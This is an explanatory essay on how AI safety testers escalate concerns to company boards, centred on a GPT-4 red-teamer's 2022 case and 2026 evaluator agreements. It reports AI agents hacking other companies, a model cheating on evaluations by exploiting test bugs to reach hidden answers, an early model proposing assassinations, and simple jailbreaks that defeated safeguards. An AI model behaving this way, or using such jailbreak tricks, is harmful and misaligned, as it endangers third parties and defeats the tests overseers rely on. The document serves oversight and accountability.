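# How safety testers' concerns reach the boards of AI companies, and how they get stopped

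## Who tests AI models, who decides, and what lies between them

Companies that develop large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour before release and often afterwards. Much of this testing is called red teaming, a term borrowed from military and computer-security practice. The tester acts as an adversary and tries to make the model give instructions for a weapon, break into a computer system or bypass its developer's safeguards. Other tests measure a model's capabilities or look for signs that it deceives its users. Some testers work for the developer and many do not, but very few have a say in whether to deploy a model, inside the company or to the public, and on what conditions. This release decision normally belongs to executives, who report to a board of directors. A tester can therefore know something that the directors would badly want to know but have no obvious way to tell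 them.

This gap drew public attention in 2026. Over the summer, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hacked into several companies, most seriously the software company Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In September, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, the developer of Claude, both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic began doing so in October. OpenAI announced its version in November, but safety researchers complained that it fell far short of the promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Where the evaluators' findings should go is also unsettled. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded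 evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for how such evaluators should report what they find.

### Four kinds of tester

Testers differ in how much they see, and also in how much they depend on the company whose model they test.

| Tester | Who pays | Who can end the access | Usual contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The developer | The developer | A manager and colleagues on a safety or security team |
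| Contractor | An agency or supplier, out of what the developer pays it | The developer or the agency | A team leader at the agency, sometimes a project manager at the developer |
| Individual external red-teamer | Usually the developer, by the hour | The developer | The staff who run the testing programme |
| External evaluator (an organisation) | Outside funders or the developer | The developer, within the terms of any agreement | A named contact at the developer, sometimes executives or directors |

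Employees generally know the most about a model. They see early versions of it and hear informally when a launch date has moved. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI staff explain that internal teams usually make the first decisions about which dangers to test for, because they know the existing results and how the developers built the model. Internal teams also do the testing when legal or intellectual-property reasons keep outsiders away. But one employer controls an internal tester's salary, work accounts and career prospects.

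Contractors belong to what companies call the extended workforce, which consists of agency staff, freelancers on longer assignments and suppliers' employees. They may write hostile prompts or grade a model's answers all day, much as an employee would. But they are not on the developer's payroll, so the developer can end their assignments without dismissing anyone. A contractor who works through a queue of tasks may also know little about the release the tasks are for.

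Individual external red-teamers are typically academics or other specialists who test a model for a few days or weeks. OpenAI hired about 50 of them to test GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. For *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) spoke to more than a dozen of these testers. Each had spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most earned about $100 an hour. One was Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, who used the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. With plug-ins that fed it scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, the model also found a place to make the compound. The testers passed their results to OpenAI, which retrained the model before launch. Many of them told Murgia that the company had done a rigorous job.

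OpenAI later set up a standing network of red-teamers. Members work under a non-disclosure agreement and are paid for their time, and OpenAI chooses whom to contact for each project. A member who annoys the company could therefore lose access without being formally removed. OpenAI could stop contacting them, and they may never learn why.

External evaluators are organisations, which gives them lawyers, a reputation and sometimes money of their own. The most prominent is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for this work, although developers have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which they meter a model's use. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Other evaluators do take money from developers. According to OpenAI's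 *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and payment never depends on the result.

Testers who decline payment still depend on the company, though. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to a six-week unpaid assessment at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce did secure the right to tell the public which requests OpenAI refused.

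Transluce's people at OpenAI are embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. The extent of that access varies considerably. At Anthropic, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Apollo Research, another evaluator, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, but under "scoped rules of access", according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Boise State Public Radio reported that if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to additional employees.

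It can also be hard to tell an evaluator from a contractor. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is one of the four assessors that OpenAI announced in November. Yet ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* noted that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. In judging a tester's route to the board, the label matters less than the factors in the table's columns, which are who pays, who can end the tester's access, and whom the tester can contact.

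### What a board does, and what it cannot see

A board of directors oversees a company, usually on behalf of its shareholders or, in a nonprofit, in service of its stated mission. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, approves the largest decisions, and is supposed to check that management has the main risks under control. Executives run the company from day to day. Chief executives often sit on their own boards, but most directors of a large company work part-time and have other careers. They meet several times a year and read papers that management has prepared. Boards commonly delegate detailed work to committees. A board safety committee is a group of directors who oversee safety and security for the whole board.

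The people who answer for a dangerous decision seldom made it themselves. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, makes this point about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI employees decided how to test an unreleased model of unknown capability, whether and how to supervise it, and how soon to resume after a partial fix. The group argues that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI on safety matters must ultimately answer for all of these decisions. A reader can accept this description of who does what without accepting the group's wider case against the company.

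Directors depend on others even for facts that look simple. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. This is roughly how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test environment to get at hidden answers. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours if they were left out, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. It considered none of these a robust measurement. A director who received only one of the three figures, with no mention of the cheating, could not have known that the figure depended on how the cheating was counted.

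METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it. METR was open about this arrangement and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Still, a board that used METR's report to check on management would have been relying partly on management's own numbers. The fact that an outside organization wrote a report therefore doesn't establish how independent its evidence is.

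Even on-site investigators may not review all the evidence themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the three researchers from METR and another nonprofit who examined the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total, and so much material that they delegated heavily to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. By the time such an account reaches a board, several people and AI agents have already chosen what to include.

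### Findings, concerns and reports of misconduct

Testers pass on three kinds of information, which people often confuse. One is a finding, which is a test result about a model. For example, testers found that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer to a task. Someone else can check this by examining the record or rerunning the test.

A concern is a tester's judgement that a finding, or the company's handling of it, creates a risk that someone senior should act on. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They then published a letter urging the company's safety leadership, among other things, to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor how models behave. Such a concern can be right even if nobody has broken a rule. Someone with the authority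 to change course needs to decide how to respond, and sensible people may disagree about what the decision should be.

The same three people alleged misconduct, saying that OpenAI had dismissed them on pretexts to punish them for speaking up about safety or for working with outsiders. OpenAI denies this and says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. To resolve a dispute like this, someone who does not report to the accused has to establish what happened.

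OpenAI's response shows that a company can accept a concern and contest a misconduct report from the same people in the same week. In an internal memo that the company gave to reporters, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, while the company continued to reject the allegation about the dismissals, KJZZ reported. A company can also find that a complainant was treated badly but was wrong about the risk.

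Most testing programmes handle findings far more easily than concerns. Ahmad and colleagues list what OpenAI's red-teamers commonly record: the prompt and the model's output, the category of danger, a risk level, and notes on the context or on how the tester chose that level. Staff then check whether an existing policy covers the example and, if none does, decide whether to write one. This is a sensible way to process several hundred bad answers, but a tester who thinks that testing began too late, or that the company plans to release the model before it can fix the problem, has no natural place to say so except the notes. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside red-teamers and the company may disagree about what counts as safe, and they write that red teaming needs thresholds set from outside and some form of accountability for the risks it uncovers.

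The scope of an evaluator's job can have the same effect. Anthropic wrote in September that embedded evaluators should be able to verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments. thezvi objected that none of the four assessments OpenAI announced in November covers this. They concern the behaviour of models and the quality of OpenAI's tests and monitoring. An assessor might well notice a broken commitment, but raising it would fall outside the agreed task.

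### The chain and the two ways round it

Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority. It usually starts when a tester tells the programme manager, who recruited the testers, wrote their instructions and collects their results. The programme manager tells the safety team what seems important, and the safety team judges how serious it is and proposes a remedy. The safety team then briefs the executives, who weigh the risk against their other goals for the release. The executives report to the board safety committee, which reports to the full board. Companies differ in the details, and in a small one the same person may hold several of these roles. In all of them, someone at each step decides what to leave out, and the tester rarely learns what it was.

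Transluce has negotiated a more direct route to the board. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions, it goes first to its contact at the company, and can then escalate to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings, even if OpenAI removes parts from the public version. On paper, this is much better than the position of a lone red-teamer with a single contact and forty hours of access. But the arrangement is new, and Transluce was not due to start work until early December 2026, so there is no record yet of how the directors respond when someone uses it.

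Two routes bypass the chain. One is the internal reporting channel, which a company sets up under a written policy (often called a whistleblowing policy) on who may report what, to whom and with what protection. A report made this way is meant to bypass the tester's own managers and go to a compliance officer, a lawyer, a hotline or, in some companies, a director. Whether contractors and outside red-teamers may use the channel depends on the policy's wording.

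The other route is to take concerns outside the company, to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public. Staff of AI companies did this repeatedly in 2026. More than a thousand of them signed an open letter in July calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, and a researcher who resigned from Anthropic with a dire warning drew lawmakers' attention. An outside tester under a non-disclosure agreement has less freedom to speak out. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing research from their work, and they treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Before a release, when a warning would be most useful, almost everything the tester knows is therefore confidential.

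## A GPT-4 tester who went to the board in 2022

In the autumn of 2022, before the public had seen ChatGPT or GPT-4, external red-teamer Nathan Labenz decided that someone senior at OpenAI needed to hear what he had found. The staff who ran the testing could not offer him a way to do this, so he reached a board member through friends. Soon afterwards, OpenAI removed him from the testing programme.

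Almost everything known about the case comes from Labenz. He kept quiet for a year before telling the story in November 2023, in an essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, and on his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, with very little explanation, and Labenz thought his experience might help people understand why. The next month 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, republished an hour of the episode with a new interview. Labenz doubted that he had caused the dismissal, and his interviewer cautioned that nearly everyone involved denied that a specific disagreement over safety was the reason.

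Labenz doesn't name the director or the friends and staff he dealt with. He also admits that he has gone over the director's words so often that his memory of them may be a little corrupted. Neither OpenAI nor the director appears to have replied publicly to his account of the removal.

Other documents support the outline of Labenz's account. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says the model finished training in August 2022, the month Labenz says he got access. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published months after OpenAI removed him, acknowledges him by name along with several dozen other testers, but this confirms only that he took part.

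### What OpenAI asked him to test

Labenz had studied chemistry and founded several companies, but he was not a safety specialist. He worked at Waymark, a small firm that makes video adverts with AI. Waymark got an early preview of the model because it was an OpenAI customer with a record of useful feedback. When an OpenAI employee asked Labenz whether the model might be useful in knowledge work, he replied that he already preferred it to going to a doctor. After the exchange, he thought OpenAI did not quite know what it had built, and he asked whether there was a safety review he could join. Staff invited him to the red team's Slack channel.

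Testers tried the model and posted what they found, with little direction or feedback. Staff told them not to run benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), a rule Labenz says he "kind of skirted" by entering individual questions by hand. He dropped his other work, spent about 80 hours a week on the model for two months and at one stage wrote half the posts in the channel. He was unpaid, as nobody at OpenAI had mentioned pay and he never asked.

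Labenz thought the red team was a poor effort. By his count it had about 30 members, of whom half were engaged and most had little skill in writing prompts. One member reported no improvement over GPT-3, and Labenz was sure this was because that person had used the model badly.

The programme ran for six months, and many of the other testers who spoke to Murgia had a higher opinion of it than Labenz did. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, and other security testers found that the model's answers became considerably safer over that time. Labenz may have seen the model at its least safe. OpenAI has said that its experts worked with early versions as well as versions whose safeguards were still in development. His verdict is best read as one unusually hard-working tester's view of the programme's first months.

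The first version Labenz tested had almost no safeguards. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and the model is trained to produce answers that score well. At this stage the scores reflected only how helpful the answers were, so the model learned to satisfy any request, whether vile or decent. In one test Labenz played a radical who wanted to slow down AI. After a few rounds the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, and when he asked for names it supplied them, with a reason for each.

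Labenz did not think this made GPT-4 too dangerous to release, because he judged that even in this state it was too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe. He was more worried about its successors. He asked the staff whether they would launch the model as it was, and they said no, but they had no timeline to give him. When he asked whether the company had set conditions for how well controlled the model must be before launch, they said they couldn't share that. They told him there was a plan for controlling later, more powerful models, but they couldn't describe it.

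He could have stopped work until he got an answer, but he kept testing. OpenAI had good reason to keep its launch plans from a few dozen outsiders. With a working channel, though, it could have told him whether written release conditions existed and who had to approve them, without disclosing the conditions.

### The "safety" version

Late in the project, OpenAI gave the testers a version with "safety" in its name and guidance that it should refuse prompts in all the unsafe categories. Labenz asked it how to kill as many people as possible, and it declined. He then asked again, adding a few words as if the model had already agreed to help, and it answered. Every simple trick like this that he tried worked, usually within minutes.

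In the essay, Labenz writes only that the safety version failed the question about killing people. On the podcast, he explained that it refused the plain question but failed an altered version. A safeguard that stops only naive users has some value, but much less than the guidance had led testers to expect.

When Labenz reported the problem, someone at OpenAI asked whether he was definitely using the new model, because they couldn't reproduce the result. Labenz says he had screenshots showing many ways to produce it. This was an ordinary finding, and staff could have handled it routinely by rerunning the prompts with him, recording the result and later telling him what had changed. Without that, he could only keep sending reports or start asking what the failures implied about the company's control of its models, and he did both.

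The tester told OpenAI that he supported launching GPT-4 because he expected the good to far outweigh the bad. He also said that the model was nowhere near under control, that he had seen no sign OpenAI was on track to fix this, and that without progress the next generation might be too dangerous to release. Staff thanked him for the feedback, but when he pressed them about their plans, they said the matter was outside the programme's scope.

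Besides his findings, he now had a concern about a model that did not yet exist. He told the staff that they were putting him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt he had to tell someone else. He had not yet decided whether that person should be inside or outside the company. As he remembers it, they did not forbid this or help him, and said more or less that he had to do what he had to do.

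At this point, OpenAI's staff could easily have given him the name of an executive, a lawyer or a director and told him what he was free to say to that person. Without a name, he could drop the matter, guess whom to approach, or ask for advice from people who knew the company better.

### From his friends to the director

Labenz asked for advice from a few friends in AI safety research whom he considered well informed. He hoped one of them would know something reassuring about OpenAI's plans, but none did. They had heard rumours about GPT-4 but no credible summary of what it could do, and Labenz gave them one. He could tell them fairly precisely how strong the model was because he had tested it for months, which included entering benchmark questions by hand.

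The weakest point in his conduct was that he described an unreleased product to friends OpenAI had not cleared to hear about it, though they were discreet and he meant well. With an adviser bound by the same confidentiality as the testers, he would not have had to choose between deciding alone and disclosing what he knew.

The friends all advised Labenz to talk to a board member rather than go public. A nonprofit board governed OpenAI, and they believed it included serious people who had joined because they cared about the long-term safety of AI. They expected these people to hear him out and look into his concerns. Labenz reached a director through one of the friends' contacts, and they met towards the end of his two months on the project.

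Labenz had expected the director to know the model about as well as he did. She had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was good, but she had never used it. She was confident she could get access if she wanted it. Labenz was astonished. He urged her to try the model herself and to investigate why its capabilities seemed to be growing faster than OpenAI's ability to control them. She thanked him and promised to look into it.

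Labenz blamed both sides for this. He wrote that a director of OpenAI should have asked to use GPT-4, but that the board had grounds to doubt Altman's candour if he had failed to make clear how much attention the model deserved. We can't tell from one conversation with one director what management had told the rest of the board, although Helen Toner, a director at the time, has since given her own account of that. The director may not have been negligent by the standards of the day, since, according to Labenz, most of OpenAI's own staff were not yet using AI intensively in their work.

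Still, Labenz had given her a claim that was easy to check. With access to the safety version and a few of his prompts, she or someone she trusted could have seen the failure in a few minutes. The question about future models would have taken longer, and she would have needed to see the company's plans and get help from someone outside the team Labenz was criticising.

### The removal

Soon afterwards, Labenz was invited to a video call with the people who ran the red team. According to his essay, they told him they had heard he was "talking to people outside of OpenAI" and were taking him off the project. On the podcast, he remembered them saying that he had been talking to "some people" and that this was not appropriate. They don't mention the director in either version.

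Another red-teamer, whom Labenz had also consulted, had told the staff. Labenz thinks this person feared that the race to build such powerful systems would speed up if word spread that they were possible. So the informant may well have been worried about safety too.

On the call, Labenz told the staff that he had spoken only to a few trusted people and had not gone to the media or posted anything online. He said those people had directed him to a board member, and reminded the staff that he had warned them of his discomfort. The staff did not change their minds. He had nobody else to appeal to, because the people removing him also ran the programme he had complained about. Someone from another part of the company could have found out exactly what he had disclosed and, even if his access had to end, made sure that OpenAI dealt with his concern.

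The director also wrote to Labenz, saying that she had spoken to the team, had learned that he was guilty of "indiscretions", and would pursue the matter internally. He is sure she used that word. In the essay he adds that the team had told her he was not to be trusted, though he may have inferred this from her note. She assured him that she would keep trying to make sure OpenAI acted safely. He did not hear from her about the matter again and never learned what she did.

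He considered taking his concerns outside the company, to a major newspaper or a member of Congress. He decided to wait, partly because he could always speak up later and partly because he had neglected the rest of his life for two months. A short reply about what the director had checked, even without the details, would have given him a better basis for that decision.

### What he thought of OpenAI afterwards

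OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few weeks later, using the less powerful GPT-3.5. Labenz tried his old red-team prompts on it the same day. Its safeguards worked far better than the safety version's had, though people soon found ways around them. He emailed the team to say how pleased he was. He also liked the decision to try the safeguards on a weaker model first.

Over the next year, Labenz's opinion of OpenAI kept improving. Altman spoke publicly about the worst risks. Microsoft researchers published detailed studies of GPT-4, and Labenz wrote that he probably wouldn't have worked nearly as hard if he had known about their project. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling far more capable AI, and it joined other developers in committing to independent testing. By the end of 2023 Labenz had told 80,000 Hours that things had always been better than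 they looked to him on the red team. He had feared that OpenAI's effort was negligent but now considered it serious, though not necessarily adequate.

His change of mind doesn't show that he was wrong to escalate, since he knew none of this at the time. If OpenAI really did have a sensible plan in October 2022, telling him a little about it might have prevented the whole affair. He later wrote to the company that telling red-teamers so little could radicalise some of them. By his account, the staff replied that they had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently. That reply is the closest thing to a response from OpenAI, and it addresses how the company ran the programme but not whether it should have removed him.

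OpenAI maintains that the GPT-4 it launched was significantly safer than the early version, but at least one problem Labenz had found remained after launch. During the red-teaming, he had submitted, in the proper format, a prompt telling the model to act as a criminal and trick someone into revealing sensitive information. In it, he warned the model that it would go to jail if the target caught on. He reran the prompt after each update to GPT-4 and reported the result, and each time OpenAI thanked him. GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023, was the first to refuse, but a subtler version of the prompt still worked. Nobody at OpenAI offered Labenz an argument for giving the problem low priority, though he could imagine a reasonable one.

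### Punishment or confidentiality?

On one reading, OpenAI punished Labenz for going over the heads of the people who ran the programme. He had told them he was unhappy and warned them that he would take the matter further, and they had not told him that this would break any rule. Labenz says the other red-teamer tipped them off that he was considering some sort of escalation, which would mean they knew about it before the call. They then damaged his credibility with the one director who was listening. Labenz says he later kept quiet about the phishing prompt partly because he had experienced some "tit for tat" from OpenAI and didn't want more.

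The other reading is that OpenAI was enforcing confidentiality on someone who, as Labenz admits, had discussed an unreleased model with outsiders. The reason the staff gave, as the essay words it, also fits his talking to friends but not to the director, since a board member is hardly someone outside OpenAI. When he warned the staff that he would tell someone beyond them, they could reasonably have assumed he meant someone at the company. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have held a grudge. It later thanked him in print, kept featuring Waymark on its website and put him in touch with a team it was funding that might need his advice.

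The second reading is the more likely explanation for the removal on the present evidence, because it rests on conduct that Labenz himself describes, whereas the tip-off about escalation is his reconstruction of what somebody else told the staff. But both motives could have played a part, since a real breach can be a convenient reason to remove a critic. General signs of retaliation, such as suspicious timing, can't settle much when the only detailed account comes from one side, though a few specific facts could.

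| Fact | Would suggest punishment | Would suggest confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| The terms Labenz had accepted | They allowed him to seek advice, or did not cover it | They barred him from describing the model to anyone outside OpenAI |
| What the other red-teamer told the staff | That he planned to go to the board | That he was telling outsiders what GPT-4 could do |
| When the staff decided to remove him | After the director began asking questions | Before they knew that he had contacted her |
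| How OpenAI treated other testers who talked | It let them stay if they had no complaint | It removed them as well |
| What the staff told the director | That he was unreliable, with no specifics | What he had disclosed, and to whom |

Labenz could settle the first of these by publishing whatever he agreed to when he joined, which he does not describe. The third matters most if his terms did forbid the conversations with his friends, because the breach would look like a pretext if the staff acted on it only after a director started asking questions. Settling that would require the dates of the tip-off, the director's first inquiry and the decision to remove him, and Labenz gives none of them.

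## Agreeing the tester's terms before testing starts

Labenz has never described the terms he accepted, so outsiders can't tell whether he was free to ask his friends for advice. Testers can avoid that kind of dispute by agreeing on a few clauses before they start, when they also have the most bargaining power. A company that wants to announce a respected evaluator has a reason to make concessions, but once the work is half done it already has much of what it wanted.

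Companies do compromise. A Reuters story published by Channel NewsAsia, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as they went on. A lone red-teamer has far less leverage than an organisation and may have to accept a standard form, but can still ask what it means and keep the answer.

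### Confidentiality

A confidentiality clause can cover nearly everything a tester knows. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes what the tester learns about the company, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself. Testers may use this information only to do their work for OpenAI and may not disclose it "to others". Read literally, this bars a tester from showing the contract to a friend to find out whether it permits a conversation with a director. It is also unclear whether a director counts as one of the "others". The excerpts are only illustrations, and the full contracts may well have exceptions for lawyers or for OpenAI's board, so a tester should look for these exceptions before signing.

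The exceptions OpenAI did publish would do little to help a tester give a warning. They cover information that is already public and disclosures required by law or court order. In one excerpt, the duty of confidence ends after two years, except for trade secrets. The special restriction on a model's outputs ends only when OpenAI releases the model, which is too late to influence the release, and the tester still needs written approval to publish.

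The agreements of November 2026 are better in one respect. Apollo Research obtained what it calls "meta-transparency" rights to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Transluce will document its own conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. These rights help readers judge how far to trust an assessment, but they don't permit an evaluator to pass on the substance of a confidential concern.

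The contract also needs a sentence allowing the tester to share anything learned during the work with a named director, and with a lawyer or adviser who accepts the same duty of confidence. This would have been a small concession for OpenAI in 2022, and Labenz would not have needed to consult his friends.

### Access

For its review of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR could send queries through an interface to the final version of the model and a "railfree" version. It could also read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI answered its questionnaire about risk. This access let METR discover how often the model cheated, but not check whether OpenAI's models were learning to evade the company's monitoring, which METR said would require deep access to internal systems.

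In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues more broadly that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo argued in September that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It added that some of the most severe risks may come from models that a company uses internally before release, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures and monitoring around a model as on the model itself.

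Two months later Apollo accepted much less. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

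Even an agreed scope can turn out smaller than the evaluator expected. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. According to Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, OpenAI took the job to be limited to a portion of the training of a single model. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. The article gives little of OpenAI's side, so it isn't clear whether the company changed the terms or the two organisations had understood them differently. More precise wording at the start would have helped in either case.

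METR's new agreement with OpenAI is also narrow. It covers misbehaviour in a single reinforcement learning run, OpenAI's largest so far, although METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. METR wrote in its proposal, quoted by Mother Jones, that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

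In its defence, OpenAI says that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, Boise State Public Radio reported. This may be true, since access can be deep but cover only a small area. But Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, said he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements during his last week there. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer, according to his statement in thezvi.

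Anthropic grades access in three tiers, which Channel NewsAsia described.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Middle | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge in public | None named |
| Highest | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

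METR's six people at Anthropic still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. These exclusions are fairly easy to defend, and METR knows about them in advance. SecureBio is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights afterwards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself, but only the highest tier comes close to doing so.

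A tester will sometimes notice a problem outside the agreed scope, however wide it is. For example, a tester checking how a model answers questions about viruses may learn that the team plans to skip the next round of tests. The agreement should allow the tester to report this. Otherwise, the company can set the report aside as out of scope, as OpenAI's staff did with Labenz's questions about future models.

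### Private conversations with staff

Documents often omit what an evaluator most needs to know. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. As she reads it, only two of OpenAI's four assessors could really talk to employees, and none had access to the internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

Anthropic has been more open than OpenAI in letting testers talk to its staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to.

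Apollo can publish what it learns in these conversations only if it finds independent proof or OpenAI attests to the information, meaning it formally states that the information is correct. Suppose an authorised employee tells Apollo that monitoring failed for a week during a training run. Apollo can look for independent proof, such as gaps in the monitoring logs, and publish the finding if the proof holds up. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to attest to what the employee said. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can announce the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the information itself.

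There are reasonable arguments for such a rule. Employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and a careful evaluator would want to check a serious claim anyway. The right to announce a refusal also puts some pressure on OpenAI, because a report with several refusals would look bad.

But Apollo can't ask OpenAI for an attestation without revealing what it has heard. If only a few approved people know about the monitoring, the company may be able to guess who talked. An employee who foresees this may say less, especially since OpenAI had recently dismissed three researchers in a dispute over sharing information with outsiders. thezvi expected those dismissals to discourage candour in the new assessments too.

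As Apollo describes the rule, though, it restricts only what Apollo may publish. An evaluator who accepts a similar rule should ask for a written right to take unattested information to the board safety committee without naming the employee. A director can then order the company to hand over the logs, which an outsider may be unable to obtain. In a proposal of 14 October 2026, summarised by Channel NewsAsia, METR also called on developers to allow private interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

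### Who controls the published text

METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a developer can hold power over a tester's report without using it. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the text. Both sides informally understood that this approval was meant to protect confidential information and intellectual property, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR was free to publish the parts that relied only on information that was public by then. But it acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

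An informal understanding of this kind can work for years. It is most likely to fail when a conclusion is so damaging that someone senior rereads the contract.

METR had already obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. As a courtesy, METR sent them a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits after reading their comments.

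The companies kept a different kind of control, because any of them could withdraw from the study for any reason, without an announcement, before approving the use of its information. A company that disliked where the study was heading could have left this way. METR also admits that wanting to stay on good terms with the companies influenced some of its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but its account is good evidence that a company can influence a report it cannot veto.

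#### Redactions

Most developers will insist on a redaction right, the contractual right to remove material from a report before publication. This is hard to object to in principle, because a detailed account of a failed safeguard could help an attacker. The terms that matter are how broadly the agreement defines removable material and whether the evaluator can tell readers that something important is missing.

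OpenAI's agreement with Transluce gives Transluce editorial control over its report, but lets OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which covers most of what an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. This limit is useful, but an executive who wants to suppress a finding can usually identify something confidential in it.

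Anthropic has given METR stronger terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, and it can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. According to UA.News, Anthropic can redact customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, but Channel NewsAsia reports that METR can't see this material at all. The difference matters because an evaluator can judge whether a deleted passage is important only if it has read the passage.

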